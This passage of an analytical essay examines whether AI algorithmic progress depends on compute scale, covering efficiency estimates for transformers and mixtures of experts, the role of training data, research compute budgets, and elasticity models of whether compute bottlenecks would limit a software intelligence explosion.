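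The competing systems were built specifically for translation, so they may well have been better than a plain LSTM, which would explain some of the difference. The translation results are good evidence that the transformer gave at least a 20-fold gain in compute efficiency at the scale where its inventors tested it, but much weaker evidence for a 1,300-fold gain at 2023 scale.

### Progress measured from a fixed starting point

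Gundlach and colleagues quantify how much the choice of reference method matters. They consider a series of ever larger models with the same design, a modern transformer with a mixture of experts. The efficiency gain from this design grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary transformers, because they assume that a mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale. Under the fitted exponents, training compute only has to grow about 3.5-fold a year to produce the 63 per cent growth.

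This is a problem for anyone who extrapolates the historical trend. Much of that trend consists of developers switching from LSTMs to transformers, which they can't repeat, and then getting more out of the transformer as their training runs grew. A future design might bring a similar jump, but a high rate measured from 2012 doesn't show that one is coming.

### Advances that need large compute

The growth rate of zero depends on mixtures of experts giving a constant gain, but larger experiments suggest that this gain also rises with scale. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They varied the number of experts while keeping the arithmetic per token constant. Loss kept falling as each token used a smaller share of the experts, down to the lowest share they tried,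 0.8 per cent. The advantage of mixtures of experts over ordinary transformers grew with compute in every design they tested.

Tian and colleagues used training runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations to predict that mixture-of-experts models would be more than 7 times as compute-efficient as ordinary transformers at 10²² operations. They then trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token, and an ordinary transformer with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better on a set of tests, with about a seventh of the compute.

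This tests the prediction on runs many thousands of times larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues. It confirms the size of the gain at only one scale, so the evidence that the gain grows with scale still comes from the smaller runs. The gain also doesn't account for memory, and the more efficient model has almost three times as many parameters to store.

Under the fitted formula, the advantage rises by roughly a quarter to a third with each tenfold increase in compute, far more slowly than the transformer's lead over LSTMs does. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, efficiency measured against ordinary transformers would grow by around 14 per cent a year, rather than not at all. The exact rate is uncertain. Forethought cites another study that put the gain at 20 times with only 10²⁰ operations, though it also found that the gain grows with scale.

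Sanderson and colleagues sorted a wider set of methods by whether they need large compute. They estimated each method's gain from published results and tested several of the methods in two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Needs large compute? | Gain in published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
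|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | No | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | No | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Sparse attention reduces computation by having each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention shrinks the cache of keys and values, which mainly reduces the resources needed to run a finished model. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention but moves less data in and out of memory.

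In the published results, the largest gains come from methods that need scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an article by one of the researchers, attributes perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain to these methods. That figure depends heavily on the transformer. The upper estimate for mixtures of experts is shaky because it compares the chip time of DeepSeek-V3 with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the two models differ in much more than their use of experts.

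The small tests give only limited support to the classification. Sparse and multi-query attention did less harm in the larger model, as expected, but they didn't help at either size. The gains that are supposed to be independent of compute shrank in the larger model. Rotary encoding, layer normalisation and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.5 times in the small model and only 1.8 times in the larger one. The tests covered just two model sizes and used short training runs, so this decline may not continue at larger scales. If it does, these methods would add little at the frontier.

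### Data against model recipes

In an experiment published in September 2026, Patel and Han varied the training text, which the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues and by Sanderson and colleagues held fixed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections run from OpenWebText, taken from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a program to pick out text likely to improve a model.

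Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and data, with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Losses on different collections of text are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the two gains combined.

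The two gains overlap, however. Changing both recipe and data raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Without overlap, the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to 44. Even the top of the error margin, 1.65 a year, gives only 20 over six years.

The overlap makes data's share of the joint progress depend on which change comes first. If both separate figures start from the 2019 recipe and data, a developer who updates the data first gains a factor of 12 from the data and only 1.25 from the new recipe, which puts data's share at 92 per cent. A developer who updates the recipe first gains a factor of 3.7 from the recipe and about 4 from the data, which puts data's share at 52 per cent.

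Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because a rule that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores across 49 combinations. But such a rule can fit most combinations well and still miss the overlap between the newest recipe and the newest data. Patel and Han also trained only one model per combination in that comparison, so chance affects the individual scores.

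Their experiment mainly measures the quality of the data. With Chinchilla's proportions, a run of 10¹⁹ operations uses fewer than 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText, with about 9 billion, is large enough. A frontier developer also needs enough good text for runs many millions of times larger. Quality also depends on the test. The Pile, a later collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than OpenWebText on these benchmarks, but it might have done better on tests of specialised knowledge.

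Gundlach and colleagues counted better data as a factor of 3 because most older web datasets in a study they cite differed by no more than that. The same study reported a factor of 10 for its own newer dataset. A gain of that size would be enough to close the remaining 6.5-fold gap between Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3,360 and the historical 22,000.

A year earlier, Millidge had made the case for data based on experience rather than experiments. He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better. He attributed most of the difference to training data that closely matches the tasks people care about, including synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. AI developers also pay experts to write problems and worked answers, and he estimated that two of the main suppliers, Scale AI and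 Surge AI, each had revenue of around a billion dollars.

Qwen3's training data was also larger, so some of its advantage comes from extra compute. And if developers choose data to suit the benchmarks, scores can rise faster than general ability. Millidge accepts this, and expects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on things nobody tests for, such as obscure forum posts. He suggested an experiment much like Patel and Han's and correctly predicted that, at least at small scale, most of the gains would come from the datasets.

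### Filtering matters less as compute grows

The best data filter depends on how much compute a developer has. Irrelevant text may crowd out useful text in small models, which have less capacity than larger ones. A strict filter also leaves less text, which a developer with a large compute budget has to repeat many times. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found that the best filter depended on compute in models that learn from images and captions. With a small budget, keeping only the best 10 to 20 per cent of the data worked best and keeping 40 per cent worked worst. With twenty times as much training, the order reversed.

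Language models trained at a large enough scale might not need data filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a raw sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it. Most of the filters clearly helped a model with 15 million parameters, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the raw text if they trained on it for long enough.

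Even scrambled text did surprisingly little harm. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order to the training data, up to eight times as much text as the original sample. Small models got worse, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the scrambled pages than without them. The exception was the largest amount, where it had not caught up by the end of training. Scrambled pages still contain information about which words occur together.

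The strictest filter kept only 2 per cent of the sample, or 14 million tokens, and a long training run has to repeat such a small set hundreds of times. Developers have far more text, so filtering stays useful for longer. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated the trend to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl. On that trend, training on raw text would overtake training on text from a standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs they consider. If that is right, developers still benefit from filtering, but probably less than small experiments suggest.

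The gain from filtering would then shrink with compute, while the gains from transformers and mixtures of experts grow. Patel and Han acknowledge that their finding that data mattered more than recipes might not hold for frontier models. But filtering is only one way to improve data, and none of these experiments tested the synthetic problems and expert-written answers that Millidge has in mind. Those could remain valuable at any scale.

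### Making large runs possible

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. They think it helped mainly by making larger training runs possible. A method that keeps a huge run stable or within its memory limits may show almost no compute-equivalent gain in a small model that never had those problems.

FlashAttention is an example. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, it had a gain of exactly 1 because it doesn't reduce the number of operations, but it cut training time from 484 minutes to 320. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations contain another example. They measured a modest gain of 1.67 from replacing SGD with AdamW, but found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer using SGD with batches larger than 128. Developers use large batches to divide a training run among many chips, so an optimizer that can't handle them would be a much bigger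 handicap at the frontier.

The comparison with LSTMs also leaves out training time. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. A developer with 1,300 times as much compute might therefore still be unable to use it to train an LSTM within a reasonable time.

Some of the historical growth in compute therefore happened because better designs could make use of it, though no experiment has measured how much. This is a reason to give model design more credit for past progress than the efficiency figures do, but not necessarily to expect more from it during a freeze on chips, when developers couldn't do larger training runs even if better designs allowed them.

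### Progress with compute frozen

The fitted curves give a rough idea of how much a compute freeze would have slowed past progress. If developers had never been able to use more than 10¹⁸ operations, switching from the LSTM to the transformer would have been equivalent to about 60 times more compute, instead of 1,300. Including the improvements that work at every scale, the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 would have been about 160-fold instead of 3,360-fold, with efficiency doubling every 18 months instead of every 11. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is a little over 60 per cent of the actual progress.

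This assumes that someone would still have invented the transformer, which may be too optimistic, although a 60-fold gain would have been hard to overlook. Without the transformer, the remaining improvements multiply to a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, or 9 per cent a year. Because progress at constant compute would have depended mostly on one discovery, the average rate over the whole period is a poor guide to progress in any particular year of a freeze.

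Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models would keep improving if compute stopped growing, because some methods help at every scale. This conclusion is compatible with the warning from Gundlach and colleagues about limits on compute. The experiments support slower progress better than a complete stop or progress at the current rate.

The same reasoning applies to legal limits on the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposal to cap runs at 10²⁴ operations, which projects that the compute needed for a given capability will fall threefold every year. If much of that fall came from methods that help only in ever larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer than projected, and there would be less need to restrict research as well.

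Data could be different, because a filter that helps at today's scale would keep helping if the scale stayed the same. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has also observed that automated researchers could test many changes to data by training models and comparing the results. That would favour fast software progress in a takeoff. However, most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested come from the same archive of web pages, and selecting from a fixed stock can yield only limited gains. Further progress would need new data, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can supply it.

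These experiments all measure how much known methods help at a given scale, but not how quickly researchers would find new ones, which matters most during a freeze. Many automated researchers working together might find another design as important as the transformer in a year, or they might find only small improvements that overlap.

### What remains unmeasured in post-training

None of these experiments includes reinforcement learning or other post-training methods, which have contributed much of the recent progress in AI. Gundlach and colleagues cover methods only up to 2023 and measure only how well models predict text. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, but nobody has published a curve showing how that gain changes with scale.

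Forethought suspects that the gain from reinforcement learning grows with model scale. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts, and in a thousand attempts a model that solves one problem in ten produces about a hundred, while a model that solves one in a thousand produces about one. Small models also seem to level off at lower scores. Millidge agrees that reinforcement learning began to work well only once the underlying models were good enough to succeed sometimes, but he credits much of their improvement to better data.

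A clean experiment on post-training would be difficult to design because post-training comes after several other stages, and a change in any of them can affect the result. Its main benefit may also be that models improve at tasks unlike those they practised, and Forethought knows of no agreed way to measure that improvement. Josephson adds that post-training research often uses smaller models but many experiments, so it could need a different amount of compute from pre-training. A finding that most pre-training gains depended on scale therefore may not hold for the post-training methods that now drive much of the progress.

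## How much compute research itself needs

Hardware could limit even a takeoff driven by algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. How much it would limit the takeoff depends on how large the experiments have to be and how far better researchers can make up for running fewer of them.

### Where a developer's compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of models it released. The total comes from investor documents that journalists had seen, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. It estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed that 40,000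 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, which gives a middle estimate of about $400 million at typical rental prices. The documents date from September 2024 and include forecasts for the rest of the year, but the final runs would have to have cost five times the estimate to make up half of the spending.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same comparison for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public. Developers of open models have published figures too. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that 82.2 per cent of the chip time for Ai2's Olmo 3 models went to tuning, failed runs and comparisons of methods. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that architecture design and tuning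 took 71 per cent of the compute for the speech model Moshi.

| Developer or model | Share used by final training runs | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | Spending |
| Z.ai, 2024–2025 | 12.3% | Spending |
| MiniMax, 2024–2025 | 22.6% | Spending |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | Chip time |
| Moshi | Under 4% | Compute |

Earlier estimates gave the final training run a larger share of development compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2, which makes the final run's share a little under half at the median. Morrison and colleagues also found a share of about half for an earlier set of models, and attribute the change since then to the greater number of training stages. Developers who only pre-train a model have one main round of experiments, whereas Olmo 3 needed at least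 six. Experiments took 68.5 per cent of the chip time in pre-training and more than 91 per cent in every stage of post-training.

These shares probably overstate how many operations go into experiments because, as Denain and Wu point out, chips sit idle more often between short test runs than during a long final run. Research spending also covers work such as generating synthetic data, which isn't a search for better methods. And the shares reflect how much compute developers choose to use for experiments, which may be more than they need. A lab that lost half its chips would drop its least promising tests first. Still, OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research and development as on final runs, so it presumably expected the work to be worthwhile.

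The 2024 breakdown may already be out of date. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Automated researchers also now use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so it may still be modest, but a lab with a fixed stock of chips will increasingly have to choose between running more automated researchers and more experiments.

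### What past discoveries needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama models up to Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the operations used in each original paper's experiments. The transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any operations, often because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and so can be tested without training a whole model. But some of these needed a lot of hardware at once. Developing ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

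About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if regulators had limited each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His totals leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that companies such as OpenAI keep secret, which together may account for most of the spending in the table above. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so they might still have made some of the innovations that exceeded the cap. A cap on each project also differs from a freeze on the total stock of chips. Under a freeze, progress could slow even if every discovery fit within a small budget, because a million automated researchers would have to share the chips. A method that can be discovered with little compute may also need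 much more to deliver its full benefit. The transformer falls well under the GPT-2 cap, but most of its estimated advantage at 2023 scale came from later growth in training runs.

Among innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the amount required grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38). If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028, and compute caps around that level might then slow research. The largest training runs have grown faster, at about 4.5-fold a year, so the experiments behind published innovations have become smaller relative to them. This suggests that researchers don't have to test every idea at nearly full scale.

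Josephson had argued that the largest advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replies that researchers first found the transformer, mixtures of experts and multi-query attention in experiments of around 10¹⁹ operations, about ten million times smaller than the frontier runs of 2025. He accepts that a method's advantage can grow with scale, but argues that the important question is whether researchers can predict that larger gain from small tests. He notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs that used a thousandth of its compute.

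That prediction concerned one design that OpenAI had already chosen. It is harder to pick the one new design in a hundred that will overtake the others at a scale nobody has tried. Greenblatt also grants that large single advances are probably easier than most to spot early. Josephson thinks leading labs now rely on medium-sized experiments with dozens or hundreds of H100s, which are small only compared with their final runs. If so, the labs can find scale-dependent methods without constant frontier runs, but they still need far more compute than "Attention Is All You Need" used.

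### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is

pace of software progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is research compute and L is research labour, human or automated, both measured as multiples of today's amount. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the starting point. ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, giving an elasticity of substitution of 1 / (1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits the gain from adding more of the other.

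Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at today's level and ρ is −0.5. Then K is 1, and the formula becomes

pace = (0.5 + 0.5 / √L)^(−2)

With four times as much labour, the bracket is 0.75 and research goes 1.8 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the speedup approaches 0.5^(−2), or 4, so adding researchers can't make software improve more than four times as fast as it does today. For any negative ρ, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ).

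| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling limits the speed of progress, so software could keep improving at the maximum pace. But if good ideas become harder to find, even unlimited labour couldn't maintain that pace without more compute. A low ceiling would therefore be a serious problem for a software intelligence explosion.

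Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, responds to a version of this argument from Epoch AI. Epoch AI had found no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used 0.7, a figure from American manufacturing, as an example. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

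### What labs' budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with figures for staff, wages, training compute and the rental price of chips. If a lab chooses the cheapest mix of compute and researchers for a given amount of research, its choices should follow

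ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a lab with a σ of 0.5 buys only 1.4 times as much compute per employee, so the share of its budget going to compute falls. A lab with a σ of 2 buys four times as much, so compute's share rises.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the labs bought so much more of it that their spending shifted from wages to compute. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. With σ above 1, a fixed stock of chips puts no ceiling on research output in the formula, because a large enough automated workforce could make up for it.

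Their second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Computation became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of each frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. The same shift in spending now supports the opposite conclusion, because labs spent a growing share of their budgets on the input whose price was rising, as they would if they couldn't do without it. The estimate for σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers would add nothing without extra frontier experiments.

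The answer therefore depends on which of the two versions is used, and the data don't clearly favour either. Whitfill and Wu note that the baseline has relatively better data. But if the baseline were the right model, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, and the estimate changes completely.

Whitfill and Wu's weakest assumption is that research compute, which labs don't publish, equals a third of training compute for every lab in every year. They base this on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio were different but constant, the error wouldn't matter much, because the constant in the regression would absorb it. It would matter if the ratio changed over time, and in the models that Morrison and colleagues studied, development compute rose from about equal to that of the final runs to more than four times as much. The assumption is a particular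 problem for the second version, because it makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction. Training compute also appears on both sides of that regression, so the fact that it explains 98 per cent of the variation is weaker evidence than it seems.

Whitfill and Wu report that their conclusions survived several checks, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the complements side of 1. Taken literally, an estimate of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace, while 2.58 implies no ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

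### Davidson's case for weaker bottlenecks

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean compute holds back a software intelligence explosion only in its later stages. One reason is that economists' estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two. Full automation could change it by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Economists also tend to find weaker bottlenecks over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whichever input has become abundant. A factory may need decades to do this, but Davidson suggests fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

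The economic estimates also describe the effect of hiring more people of the same kind, but automated researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee, and the median answer was six times. Better researchers could choose more promising experiments, design them to give clearer answers, run them at smaller scale and stop failing ones early. They could also work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better scaffolding. If even one of these approaches avoids the compute bottleneck, labs can concentrate on it.

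Davidson also argues, after talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, which rules out most of the economists' estimates. This is the weakest part of his case, since the highest possible speed is what is in dispute. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

His most important argument is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means to run them. When software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The number of experiments would then grow alongside labour during a takeoff, so the formula's assumption of a fixed input would be false. Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this benefit because better software also makes the largest model more capable, so an experiment at 1 per cent of that model's size still takes 1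 per cent of the lab's training compute.

Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. A reader objected that an individual lab can keep running the same number of these experiments if its research budget grows along with its training runs. OpenAI's spending is consistent with that objection. The $4.5 billion it spent outside final training runs in 2024 would have paid for about 11 more runs the size of GPT-4.5, or 1,100 runs at a hundredth of the size. The historical record therefore can't show that labs would progress as quickly without near-frontier experiments. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and Davidson accepts that this will slow research to some extent, however many chips a lab has.

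He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. He says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That seems to overstate the similarity, because with a thousand times as much labour the formula gives a pace of 10 when ρ is −0.2 and 32 when ρ is 0.

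### Applying the formula to the past

Another reader tested the argument by imagining a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times slower than a typical lab employee. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.5, the formula implies that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up progress at most fourfold. Real labs, with ordinary human staff, are obviously far more than four times as fast as that lone researcher would be.

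Davidson answers that equal weights make sense only when both inputs are useful at the margin. Labs today pay high salaries and their researchers still ask for more chips, so neither input seems to be the only constraint. In the imaginary world, extra chips would be worthless because the one researcher couldn't use them. The formula can still describe that world if the weights stay as they are today. With a thousandth of today's labour and all of its compute, a ρ of −0.5 gives about 1/270 of today's pace. Unlimited labour would still raise the pace to four times today's, which is more than 1,000 times the imaginary world's starting pace.

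This removes the absurd ceiling, but the formula still fits the past poorly. The reader estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012, while labour at the frontier had grown by three or four. Compute per researcher was therefore at least 10,000 times lower in 2012. If the two inputs are balanced today and ρ is −0.5, compute constrained progress so severely in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped it up by less than 1 per cent, which the reader found hard to believe. The formula also predicts that the share of lab budgets spent on compute would fall as compute got cheaper, but that share rose.

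Davidson agreed that this counts against any ρ below −0.2 when the input is raw compute. The argument is weaker when the input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less. He guesses that the number has fallen slightly in ten years, while effective labour has grown perhaps tenfold. If near-frontier experiments are the input, labs also have to keep spending more on compute just to hold the number of experiments steady, and their spending has indeed grown. So the low ceilings are hard to defend if small experiments are good enough, but remain possible if researchers need experiments that grow with frontier models.

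### Cutting compute fivefold

Greenblatt has estimated what would happen if a lab lost four fifths of its compute. He uses the version of the formula in which ρ is 0, where the pace of progress is proportional to a power of each input. The survey figures behind AI 2027, a scenario of a fast takeoff, imply an exponent of about 0.43 for experimental compute. With the same human researchers, algorithmic progress would slow by a factor of

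5^0.43 ≈ 2

After full automation, the cut would hurt twice, because the lab could run fewer experiments and also fewer automated researchers. Each remaining researcher would be as fast and as able as before. The researchers also work in parallel and partly duplicate one another's efforts, so losing some of them costs less than slowing them all down. The survey figures imply an exponent of 0.32 for their number, and the slowdown becomes

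5^(0.43 + 0.32) ≈ 3.3

Greenblatt rounds this up to 3.5 because he expects experiments to matter more once labour is plentiful. If he is right, software progress would depend more on chip supply during a takeoff than it does now, but it would continue at more than a quarter of its previous pace.

These estimates depend much less on ρ than the ceilings do. With equal weights and an unchanged human workforce, a fivefold cut in compute slows research by a factor of 2.2 if ρ is 0 and by a factor of 3 if ρ is −1. Two people could therefore largely agree about the effect of export controls even if one expects almost no ceiling and the other expects a ceiling of 2.

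### Measuring the bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are too unreliable to settle the dispute and that experiments are the best way to improve them. The most direct experiment, which Cunningham and colleagues propose, would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, but labs could vary the amount of AI labour instead. Labs could also publish how much compute they use for experiments in each area of research and how that changes over time. These figures would replace the fixed ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data. A record of how often the best method in small tests was still the best at full scale would help show whether researchers need near-frontier experiments at all.

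As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help to set the weights in the formula but would say little about the ceiling. With equal weights, doubling labour speeds up research by 41 per cent if ρ is 0 and by 33 per cent if it is −1, and managers cannot guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times as much labour, research speeds up tenfold if ρ is 0 and twofold if it is −1. An experiment that gave some teams a hundred times as much AI labour on the same compute budget would therefore be much more informative, at least about the kinds of research that AI systems can already do.

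## How quickly compute can be increased

A lab that lacks the compute for its experiments can try to get more chips, but they help only if they arrive before the takeoff ends. If new chips took two years to arrive, ordering them would be useless in a six-month takeoff but not in a five-year one.

### Chips, data centres and training runs

Analysts usually express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would perform as many operations per second. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's total stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also found that the capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 on.

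The stock of computing capacity will soon grow at about the same rate as sales, because most of it is new. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up 60 per cent of all the capacity ever sold, and the last two years' chips make up 84 per cent. So if factories only repeated last year's output, the stock would still grow by 60 per cent in the next year.

The capacity of the largest single data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. xAI's Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 in May 2026. The rate is uncertain because Epoch AI based it on only ten data points, some of them from the same site at different dates. When it allowed for errors in the estimated capacities and dates, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI also expected growth to pause after Colossus 2, which was projected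 to have 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027, followed by two sites more than three times the size of Colossus 2 around the end of that year.

Training compute has grown fastest. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for notable AI models of all kinds, and attributes this mainly to larger supercomputers. Longer training runs also contributed, but runs can't keep getting longer. A lab that trains for a year instead of three months gets four times the compute, but it misses most of the methods discovered during the run. Partly for this reason, Redwood Research expected growth in training compute to fall to about 3.5-fold a year.

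| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth in six months at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Total stock of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 2.2-fold |

### From order to operation

How long a lab must wait for new compute depends on how much it wants. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated what causes the delay for orders of different sizes and how long it lasts.

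| What the lab has to wait for | Size of investment | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

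A cloud company can provide a thousand H100s within days. In two months, those chips can complete a training run of about 10²⁴ operations, which would have been near the frontier a few years ago. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips usually has to buy them and wait for delivery. Meta, for example, waited six months for 10,000.

Installing hundreds of thousands of chips often requires a new building. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus 1 data center in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical. A site ten times the size of Colossus 1 as it stood in 2025 would need more than a gigawatt, the output of a large power plant, and such plants have taken two to six years to build in the United States. Companies can save some time by opening a site in stages, using the first buildings while they finish the rest.

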